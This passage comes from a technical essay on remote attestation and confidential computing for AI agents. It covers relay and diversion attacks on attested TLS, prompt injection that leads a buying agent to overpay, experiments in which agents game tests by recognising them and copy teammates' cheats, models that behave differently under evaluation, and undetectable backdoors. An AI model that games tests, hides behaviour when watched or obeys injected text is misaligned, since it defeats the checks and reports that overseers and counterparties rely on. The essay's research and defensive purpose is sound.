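The penalty also falls on the company, while an employee who steals a secret risks losing their job and perhaps going to prison. The $10 million in the table is an illustration, but any plausible figure is far below $135 billion. The last row applies to private keys and to datasets like A's, which a thief can copy in full at once.

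For a small sale, then, A has little reason to fear that cloud companies will conspire. A technician or B's owner is more likely to forge a quote. The formula doesn't protect A against a company that obeys a legal order, because the company would face no penalty.

### Foreign chip makers and open hardware

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the three clouds are all American, so using several of them does not remove the risk of American legal orders. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers and the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, question whether confidential computing can give Europe digital sovereignty. Customers still have to trust the hardware maker. Eisoldt and colleagues report that in German healthcare, the certification body gematik requires TEEs that technically prevent infrastructure providers from reaching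 patients' keys, but the cloud services they reviewed still required trust in the provider.

Agents from rival countries could run the same program on chips from both countries and accept a result only if the two outputs match. Neither chip maker could then falsify the result alone, but either could still leak the data.

Open hardware is a more ambitious response. The essay describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to build TEEs from public designs. Its planned signing chip would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Researchers are also developing ways to check, without damaging a finished chip, that the factory followed the design. The signing chip alone is a four-year project, and the full TEE still needs a feasibility study.

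The essay calls this the only way to build networks that anyone can join without an endorsement. But A cannot inspect B's chip over the internet, and a public design does not show which key belongs to which chip. Someone would still have to examine the chip and vouch for its key, though A could choose an inspector it trusts instead of accepting the manufacturer's word.

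## Whether the quote belongs to the agent at the other end

Even if everything in a quote is true, it may describe a different machine from the one A is talking to. A quote is only data, and anyone who receives one can pass it on.

Suppose B's owner runs two machines. The honest one runs the published program in a TEE. The other is an impostor, an ordinary server with a program that keeps every sample. A connects to the impostor by mistake, and then:

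1. A sends a fresh random number and asks for a quote.
2. The impostor sends the same number to the honest machine, as if it were a customer.
3. The honest machine returns a genuine quote that contains the number.
4. The impostor gives this quote to A.

This is a relay attack. A finds the right measurement, its own random number and a valid chain of certificates. The impostor could also be someone with no connection to B's owner. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads whatever the client sends and forwards it to the genuine service. The client gets correct answers, which give no sign of the attack.

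In the first section, the quote also contained B's public key, and A could encrypt the sample to that key so that an impostor couldn't open it. But most software sends data over TLS, the protocol that protects most internet traffic, and TLS uses the public key differently.

### Three moments to add a quote

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. If A is the client and B the server, it goes roughly like this:

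1. Each side sends a random number and its half of a key exchange. Each combines its own secret with the other's half, and both arrive at the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper can't compute.
2. B sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. An ordinary certificate comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a domain name.
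3. Both sides use the shared secret and the handshake messages to derive the keys that encrypt their data.

B uses its private key here only to sign, so someone who steals it can't decrypt a recorded connection. They can still start a new handshake with A and sign it as B.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, sort designs for attested TLS by when B's machine signs the quote:

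| Moment | Method | Attacks known in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | B puts an existing quote in its certificate | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | B requests a new quote and sends it with its certificate | Relay and diversion |
| After the handshake | A asks for a quote over the finished connection | None |

Replay of an old quote is possible with the first method because B's machine signs the quote before A has sent a random number.

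### Seven designs that allow relay attacks

For *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet examined seven designs that add the quote during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The designs differ in what B's program puts into the quote's free field. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list where developers have used them:

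| Value in the free field | Used in |
|---|---|
| A's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's private AI in WhatsApp, after an audit and before a later update |
| A separate random number for attestation | – |
| The "early exporter", a value computed from A's first message | – |
| B's public key | – |
| Attestation number and early exporter | – |
| Attestation number and B's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's updated design, and a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
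| Attestation number, B's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of a draft internet standard |

All seven allow relay attacks under the paper's threat model. The attacker can intercept and change messages between A and B, and has the private half of the temporary key that B's program uses to sign the handshake. The attacker does not have the chip's attestation key, and the hash function and key exchange are sound. The analysis covers only connections in which B, the server, proves its identity and A does not. It excludes handshakes that start from a previously shared key.

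Some of the attacks don't need the stolen key. If the free field contains only a random number, the impostor can pass that number on, as in the example above. Using A's TLS number doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the client in its own connection to the honest machine and can choose the same number.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who had compromised one session could have reused its quote on fake servers indefinitely. After the audit, Meta added the client's TLS number to every quote. Trail of Bits writes that this ties the quote to a specific connection, but two connections can contain the same number.

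If the free field contains B's public key, the impostor does need the stolen key. It obtains a genuine quote from the honest machine, then uses the key to sign its own handshake with A.

The underlying problem is that none of the seven values depends on the connection's shared secret. An impostor in the middle has one connection to A and another to the honest machine, with a different secret for each. If the honest machine's quote contained a value derived from its own connection's secret, A would compute a different value and reject the quote.

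Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels of binding: to the shared secret, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and to the keys that encrypt the data. Their proposed fix changes the message in which B signs the handshake, and reaches the second level. A quote sent during the handshake can hardly reach the third, because the data keys depend on all of B's handshake messages, including the one with the quote, so the quote would have to contain a value computed from itself. A quote requested after the handshake avoids this problem.

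### How an attacker could get the key

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina develop Cocos AI, a system for computing on private data in TEEs. In *TLS and TEEs*, they accept the finding but stress that their old protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the TEE. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker has little time to use a stolen one.

A better binding would not help against an attacker who can read the program's memory at will, because the attacker could take A's sample from there. It does help when only the signing key leaks, which could happen if B's owner supplied the key at start-up and kept a copy, or if a bug in the program exposed it. Weak random numbers are another possible cause. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random values while reporting success. A can read in B's source code that the program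 generates its own key, but can't tell from a quote how random that key is.

### Diversion to another genuine machine

In a diversion attack, A reaches the wrong machine, which has a valid quote of its own. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this problem in Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and in a draft standard for attestation during the handshake. Both replace the ordinary certificate with the quote. The measurement doesn't include the server's name, so an attacker could redirect the client to another data centre (FOSDEM conference slides, 2026).

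The new destination could be a server in a garage with an interposer attached, as long as it runs the same image. A could also reach the wrong company's copy of a widely used trading agent and send money to it.

An ordinary certificate helps with the second problem because it shows who controls the domain name, but it doesn't make later connections to that domain attested. Flashbots' *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* points out that one domain can have several certificates, so A needs evidence for each connection. To rule out the garage, A also needs one of the location checks described in the previous section.

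### Repairs since the disclosure

The researchers reported the relay problem to a vendor in October 2025. It became CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on AMD and Intel chips. There was no patch at the time.

Cocos AI has since moved its quotes to after the handshake. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe the new value in the free field, which is

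H( B's public key, E(A's random number) )

where E is a function that both ends compute from the secrets of their TLS connection. They say this reaches the second level of binding. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two more advisories, both with a severity of 9.1. One said that its software could accept an AMD quote with an empty or missing free field, in which case a well-designed value gives no protection.

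Other projects have followed:

- **Confidential Computing Consortium:** It archived its vulnerable project on 22 July 2026. The next day, the authors of the draft standard withdrew version 10.
- **Privasys:** It moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) and *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) list fixed versions of two other Privasys components.
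- **Edgeless Systems:** OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix. Earlier in September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable.
- **Meta:** Sardar and colleagues also listed its updated design as vulnerable.

Sardar and colleagues count 14 published advisories and vulnerability records, but three of them describe the same Cocos AI flaw. They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its severity score is higher than those of BadRAM and Fabricked. That comparison is unconvincing because WireTap and TEE.fail, which both let attackers forge quotes, have no scores.

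They also argue that when agents deal with each other, a quote gives evidence of an agent's technical state but doesn't show what the agent has authority to do, who answers for its actions, or whether anyone can still intervene. They recommend treating attestation as one input into governance.

### The unfinished standard

The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group focuses on attested connections. By late October 2026 it had adopted only a document on use cases and security goals, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Two competing protocols were still individual proposals.

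The first puts a quote in the handshake and can request more afterwards. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) presents it as a method that works with any attestation technology and lets both sides attest. Sardar and colleagues object that its handshake quote still contains no value derived from a shared secret. They add that the later quotes might prevent a relay, but that the handshake quote would then only add complexity. They were discussing version 6, and version 7 came out on 20 September.

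The second proposal leaves the handshake unchanged and requests the quote afterwards. Sardar co-wrote it, as Sardar (2026) states in a message to an IETF mailing list, so the criticism of the first proposal doesn't come from a neutral party, but the ProVerif models are public and other IETF participants have reproduced the results. A practical drawback of the second proposal is that the connection can carry data before attestation is complete, so A's program must hold back the sample until it has checked the quote.

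Under both proposals, every new connection still has to wait for a fresh quote. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* reports that a TDX quote took about 39 milliseconds on Google Cloud and that simultaneous requests queued, so twenty-five new connections would take about a second. For busy services, Flashbots went back to reusable quotes in short-lived certificates, so the client can't tell exactly how old a quote is. Two agents negotiating one sale can use a single connection and wait only once.

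### A broken protocol or broken hardware

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply to the press coverage, Van Lare (2026) says that the researchers broke a protocol design, not the hardware. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. The claim is correct about the relay attack, which uses a genuine quote and can be fixed without new chips.

The researchers assumed that the hardware was sound and didn't test it. De Meulemeester and colleagues have forged TDX quotes, so that assumption can fail. A hardware attack can also help a relay attack, since it is one way to steal the signing key that the relay may need.

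Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to set up the connection. This could work well inside one company. Two strangers would need someone to give them the secret, and its delivery would also need protection against relay. Van Lare also claims that diversion becomes impossible because an impostor with identical software couldn't attest. But an impostor who has a machine with a genuine chip can run the same software and attest, and would receive the secret unless someone also checked the machine's identity.

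### Checks for two agents

If both agents need proof, each has to attest to the other. The analysis of the seven designs doesn't cover this case. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a way to attest the client's program, and a relayed quote fails in its formal model.

When both agents run the same image, as in one of the solutions to mutual verification, an impostor could also ask A for a quote and send it straight back to A as its own. In *SEAT Architecture*, Ritz, Fossati and colleagues call for values specific to both the session and the direction, which would prevent this.

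Before A treats a quote as B's, it should make these checks, and B should do the same for A:

1. **Identity.** If it matters whose agent B is, A checks an ordinary certificate as well as the quote. The IETF group's use-case draft likewise wants attestation to complement authentication, not replace it.
2. **Connection.** After the handshake, A sends a new random number and computes the expected free field from its own copy of the connection's secrets. The field should also include B's public key and a label showing that the quote is B's. A rejects any other value, including an empty one.
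3. **Key.** A confirms from the source code that B's program generates its private key inside the TEE and never exports it.
4. **Machine.** If physical access is a concern, A compares the machine identifier in the evidence with a record it trusts.
5. **Timing.** A sends the sample only after these checks, and over the same connection. If the connection drops, A asks for a new quote.

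## What changes after the program is measured

If every check in the previous section succeeds, A knows that it is connected to B's machine and which image that machine loaded. But the chip measures the image before the program starts. The program then reads settings, calls a language model, retrieves earlier conversations and acts on text from strangers, and any of these can change what it does with A's sample.

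Suppose B runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD chip. The initial image contains a container, a program packaged with the libraries it needs. Everything else, including the settings file and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the language model), arrives after launch.

| What changes | Does the launch measurement change? | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
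| Code in the container | Yes | The quote |
| Settings file on a disk that the host attaches | No | A hash that the program records before reading the file |
| Boot tables that the host supplies | No | A check by the measured firmware |
| System prompt | No | A recorded hash |
| Tool on another server | No | A quote from that server |
| Stored memory | No | A counter, if someone restores an old copy |
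| Model called over the network | No | A quote from the model's host |
| A bug that lets an attacker take over the program | No | Sometimes a record of the program's execution |
| Instructions hidden in text the agent reads | No | Sometimes the agent's later actions |

B's developer could change some of these answers to "yes" by putting the file, or its hash, into the image. This would work for the system prompt, but not for memories that do not exist yet.

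### Settings and boot tables in WhatsApp's AI service

Meta built Private Processing to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without letting its own staff read them. Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). Meta fixed 16 before the launch, partly fixed four, and left eight less serious ones unfixed.

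One serious flaw was that the measurement did not cover a disk image of settings and certificates that the host attached to each virtual machine. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that Linux passes to a program when it starts. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load an extra code library into the program. An engineer with access to the host could have put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as a harmless file, and used this variable to run it. The library could then have copied out users' messages while their phones continued to accept the quote. Trail of Bits reports that Meta now allows only safe characters in these values and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

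Another flaw involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host supplies them when a virtual machine starts. Some contain small programs that the operating system runs to set up devices, and these programs can read and write memory. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a nonexistent device, with a set-up program that wrote a number they chose to an address in the virtual machine's memory. The tables are not part of the initial memory, so the measurement stayed the same.

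In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used such tables to insert their own code into the kernels of confidential virtual machines running Linux and Windows. The attack does not depend on the type of processor. As a defence, they built a sandbox that limits the tables' programs to safe areas of memory, and tested it on 18 virtual machines from real clouds. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), a patch proposed for Linux that April, likewise blocks these programs from accessing a virtual machine's private memory.

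Meta changed its start-up firmware to check the tables. B's owner can't do the same on the big clouds, including Google's, where some boot tables are unsigned. A can still require B's kernel to have a defence like the sandbox, provided the evidence from B's machine identifies the kernel.

### Recording what loads later

The usual remedy is to add a hash of each new file to a register that software can extend but not reset, like the running log in TEE_HEE's quote. The program must record each file before reading it, because otherwise a malicious file could take control first and record a harmless file's hash in place of its own. An attacker who takes control later cannot erase earlier entries but can stop the program from adding new ones.

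*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. The AMD chip measures a small monitor, which runs with the highest privileges and records the software that loads after it. For each request, Omega also identifies the agent's code, the model and any files that adjust it, the rules the agent must follow, the user's input and the result.

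In Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output 0.2, for a total of 25.7 seconds. Later requests take far less time because Omega can reuse much of this work. But the prototype did not yet separate the monitor from the agents by privilege level, and the performance tests ran without the recorded start-up. The timings are therefore better evidence of the design's overhead than of its resistance to attack. Omega also assumes that a component that has passed its check keeps behaving as measured.

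*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes similar checks for agents from different organisations. In its simulation, comparing the caller's model and system prompt with approved versions stopped every attempt to replace either. Without any of the system's defences, every model replacement succeeded, as did 73 per cent of the prompt replacements. But the simulation did not use a TEE, so a dishonest operator could have reported the approved values while running something else.

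A could ask B for a new quote every hour, but the launch measurement would stay the same because the chip takes it only once. A new quote can show a change in the firmware version or in a register that software extends, but not an attacker who took over the program through a bug and recorded nothing in a register. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* proposes an architecture that also checks running software and its behaviour, but describes attestation at run time as "largely undefined".

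### Updates and public logs

If B's owner launches a new image, the measurement changes, and A has to decide whether to accept a version that may not have existed when A's developer wrote A's code.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains how Meta uses a public log to handle updates. Before releasing a component, Meta sends its hash to Cloudflare, which adds it to the log and signs it. Phones refuse to connect to a machine unless its components have valid signatures. To check them, the phones need to know Cloudflare's public key, but not every approved version.

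Base image versions expire after weeks, and model versions expire after months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn components every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. A host could try to revive an expired version by setting the clock back, so the virtual machines get the time from an authenticated source and track it with an AMD timer that the host cannot influence.

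The log makes it hard for Meta to give one user a special version in secret, but the version everyone gets may still be malicious. The security goal in the audit was "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer might have avoided discovery by replacing the firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of a start-up file's hash instead of all 32. Finding a malicious file whose hash has the same first 4 bytes takes about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. The altered firmware would be in the log, but reviewers could not rebuild the image from its source, so they would have to notice the change in compiled code.

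Meta has since automated its builds, but Trail of Bits writes that full reproducibility remains difficult. The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Meta calls it a simple log, without the tree of hashes that some public logs use to expose deleted entries. Meta keeps the contents of models and system prompts private, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but not how. Auditors can get more access, and NCC Group (2025) included prompt templates in its review of the service.

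Discovering the problem later would not help A if B had already leaked the dataset. A could accept only versions that had been public for a month without objections, but it would then also reject a new version with an urgent security fix.

### Certifying properties instead of bytes

A may not care which version B runs as long as that version erases the sample when the talks fail. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 proposal by Haldar, Chandra and Franz called semantic remote attestation, which certifies properties of a program instead of its bytes. A trusted software layer runs the program and attests to properties that the layer can check or enforce, such as which network addresses the program may contact.

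Property-based attestation, also from 2004, can use an outside certifier. The certifier signs the measurements it approves, as the auditors do in Apache Teaclave's method, but also states which property each program has. B's developer can then release updates without asking A to change its reference value or showing A the source code.

The certifier has to examine each new version and withdraw the certificate if someone finds a flaw. Some properties are much easier to certify than others. For example, software can block every network address outside a list, but no simple rule can ensure that an agent bargains in good faith.

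### Restoring an old copy of the disk

An agent that has to survive a restart must save its memory to disk. A TEE can encrypt the data first, but the operator can still copy the encrypted disk and restore the old copy later. This is called a rollback attack. It has the same effect as the replay of old memory described earlier, but it requires no interposer.

Suppose B's program lets its owner ask ten questions about A's sample before deciding whether to buy the dataset, and saves the count to disk. The owner copies the disk, asks ten questions, restores the copy and asks ten more. By repeating this, the owner could learn most of the sample without changing the program.

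Omega prevents rollback by storing an agent's long-term memory as a log of numbered entries and keeping the latest number in a trusted counter. If the disk's last entry is number 38 but the counter is at 48, the disk is out of date. The counter must be kept where the operator cannot reset it, for example on a group of machines with different owners. This design can lock out an honest agent if the machine crashes after the counter increases but before the disk saves the new entry.

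Meta's service avoids the problem by storing no messages. The user's phone sends the earlier conversation with each request. This works for summarising messages, but not for an agent that must keep a record of debts even when the other party would prefer to leave them out.

The encryption also has to work. Trail of Bits found flaws in confidential computing systems that use the LUKS2 disk encryption format. The flaws let anyone with access to the disk extract secrets and change the contents. Even with sound encryption and a counter, the latest saved memory can be false. The Spore.fun agent, for example, came to treat someone else's token as its own.

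### Bugs and hidden instructions

An attacker who exploits a bug can change what a program does without changing the measured image. Control-flow attestation tries to detect this by recording the path execution takes through the code. A trusted component hashes the sequence of jumps, and the checking party compares the hash with those of the sequences the program allows. If an attacker diverts the program into code it should not reach at that point, the hash will not match any of them.

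This is easiest with small programs, because even thirty independent yes-or-no choices allow 2^30, or about a billion, paths. The method can also miss an attack that changes only data, such as the price in an offer, because the program may still follow an allowed path.

Language models add a harder problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. A could add an instruction to its sample for the buyer's agent to accept any price. If B's model treats the instruction as coming from its owner, B may overpay. The model can process this text with the same code as any other text, so even a complete record of the jumps might look normal. Nguyen and Husain write that their checks do not defend against instructions hidden in a request's data.

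The Proof-of-Guardrail system of Jin and colleagues, described in the first section, can show that a particular guardrail ran, such as a filter for harmful text, but the quote would be just as valid if the guardrail gave the wrong answer. In their March 2026 paper, the content filter Llama Guard 3 found only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail found 81 per cent of the false statements.

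Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail to find ways around it. The developer's unmeasured agent could also bypass the guardrail if a flaw let it run commands inside the TEE. They suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the developer. In their tests, the guardrail's model ran on an outside service, so the quote identified the code that called the model but not the model itself. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, over 18 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent.

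### Checking what an agent does

Since no filter catches every hidden instruction, some systems limit the actions an agent can take after reading one. Omega checks each call to a tool or another agent against rules that the agent cannot change, such as a limit of one purchase or a list of files it may open.

Bodea and colleagues tested these rules against five types of attack, using the model GPT OSS 120B and simulated tools. Hidden instructions succeeded about 98 per cent of the time without the rules and never with them, though one type of attack was blocked only because a person had to confirm the action. They wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so new attacks might succeed more often.

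The rules stopped the harmful actions but did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. The agent made the right tool call in 99 per cent of tasks with clean text, 71 per cent with hidden instructions, and 81 per cent with both hidden instructions and the rules. An agent can also do damage within its rules. If B may spend up to $500, a hidden instruction can make it pay $500 for a dataset worth $100.

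TRACE, a new specification, is meant to give evidence of such rules a common format. *TRACE v0.1* describes a signed record, backed by hardware attestation, of the policy an agent ran under, its hardware environment, the class of data it used and the tools it called. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the research institute TII developed the specification, and OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The June version was a developer preview that could change before version 1.0. With a TRACE record, A could learn which policy applied to B, but A would still have to judge whether the policy was strict enough.

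Li and colleagues designed AEGIS to check whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job on shared research computers, where an agent often has access to all of its user's projects. Each job has a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data it may use. A collector on each machine records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or starts programs, and sends a signed report every second. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile and can slow down, suspend or stop the job. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one may leave data in a shared folder for another to smuggle out.

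AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials. In a controlled comparison, three simpler defences each caught two of the four, and another caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. These tests were small. In the controlled comparison, AEGIS caught an attack through a compromised tool only when it also searched for known patterns of hidden instructions, and an attacker could reword those instructions. A profile that allows too much also lets harmful actions through.

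AEGIS depends on the machine's kernel and the cluster's operator being trustworthy. This is reasonable for a university checking agents on its own computers, but if B ran on its owner's server, the owner could falsify the reports. For A to rely on the reports, the collector and the kernel would have to run inside a TEE and be part of the attested software.

AEGIS also acts only after it detects a violation. In the trials, detection took about half a second, and between 50 and 519 bytes had typically escaped by then. That would be a tiny part of most datasets, but it is enough to hold a 256-bit private key, which is 32 bytes long.

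## What a hash of model weights tells about behaviour

The registers described in the previous section can also identify an AI model. Before loading the model, B's program hashes the weights (the file of numbers that defines the model) and adds the hash to a register. B's quote then contains this hash, so A can identify B's model as precisely as B's kernel.

Knowing the identity of a model is less useful than knowing the identity of ordinary code. If B's trading program is 300 lines long, A's developer can read it, find the instruction that erases the sample, and perhaps prove that the program always reaches it. According to a report listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making this kind of formal verification feasible at a much larger scale.

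A model's eight billion weights are numbers set by training, and none of them is an instruction to erase anything. The model's reaction to an offer depends on how those numbers combine with the text it is reading. People can run the model and partly interpret its internal activity, but nobody can yet work out from the weights alone what it will do in every situation. A learns even less from the hash, because A can't recover the weights from it.

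### What a matching hash establishes

A weight hash is useful when somebody has already examined a copy of the model. If an auditor tested a model and published its hash, and B's quote contains the same hash, then B loaded exactly the model that the auditor tested. B's operator cannot have retrained it or replaced it with a cheaper one.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different providers. Likely causes include quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and differences in prompt templates and serving software. A weight hash would reveal a quantised file, but not a different template or different serving software. To detect those, A also needs hashes of the template and the software.

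The hash also changes when someone saves the same weights in another file format, so the new hash gives A no evidence that the auditor's results still apply.

### Why the same input can give different answers

A model's answer depends on its whole context, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any tool results. It also depends on sampling, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same context should give the same answer.

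The same model weights and input often don't produce the same output, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 102 different sums from adding the same eight numbers in random orders.

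The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU divides up its additions. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server would repeat its results exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests, but one user can't control how many other people are using the server.

A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a model choosing "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75 per cent against 43.91 per cent for "have". In another run it chose "have", by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, so every later token in the two runs followed from a different word.

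Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed only in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and its answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that batching still changes answers at temperature zero.

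Operators can avoid the batch effect by making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that does this, though it usually runs 25 to 45 per cent slower as a result. A different type of GPU can still give a different result.

If A reruns B's model on a record of their negotiation and gets "accept" where B declined, that does not prove B cheated, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. If the attested program allows repeated runs, B's owner can exploit this variation by rerunning the model until it gives a convenient answer. The program should therefore allow only one run per offer and take the random numbers for sampling from a value that A helped to choose.

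### The same weights in different company

Other agents can change a model's behaviour far more than rounding does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents were given programming problems where one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail this test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, which the instructions forbade.

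Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. All these agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna with unchanged weights, so a hash of the weights would have been identical in every case.

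A single sentence had a large effect on how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

B's owner might be able to exploit this without changing the weights, by filling B's memory with invented deals in which cheating went unpunished. Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the effect on a negotiating agent could be smaller. A partial remedy is to start every deal with an empty context. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents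 that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time.

The experiments also show why A might care which model B runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the same situation, most agents based on OpenAI's models cheated. But such results may not hold in another setting. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and others in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

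### What 3,000 successful tests can show

Suppose an auditor gives B's model 3,000 test negotiations and it keeps its word in all of them. If the model breaks its word with probability f each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − f)^n.

If a model's failure rate f is 0.1 per cent, the probability of seeing no failures in n = 3,000 tests is about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so an auditor who sees no failures can state with 95 per cent confidence that f is at most about 0.1 per cent. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit on f after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

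A rate of 0.1 per cent still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. The auditor would need about three million failure-free tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

For a single sale, 3,000 tests could be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, A gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 without a deal. If the only risk is a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, it is worthwhile for A to go ahead unless being cheated would give it a payoff below about −2,000.

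This calculation applies only to inputs like those in the test. The auditor learns much less from 3,000 versions of the same ten negotiations than from 3,000 different ones. If the auditor tested the model alone, the result would not cover a team like Vaid's. Above all, B's owner chooses inputs deliberately. If one message in a billion makes the model break a promise, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an owner who knows the message can send it every time.

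The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that keeps its word only when it suspects it is being tested could pass all 3,000 tests. This problem is growing as models improve. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful research on model internals.

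The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate how often a model would fail in rare ways, even if those failures never appeared in a test. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to track the structure that a model acquires during training and calculate the failure rate from it. Winer also lists what the researchers still need for this method, so A can't use it yet.

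### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A model's maker can deliberately hide a failure of this kind. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few of its digits, and could sell this service to applicants.

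Their first construction works with any model and relies on digital signatures. The maker adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When the maker inserts a valid signature, the component sets the output.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient algorithm that can only query the backdoored model can tell it from the original. Finding even one input on which the two differ would amount to forging a signature. Seeing the maker use the backdoor doesn't help anyone else use it. However, someone with the weights might notice the extra component, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it.

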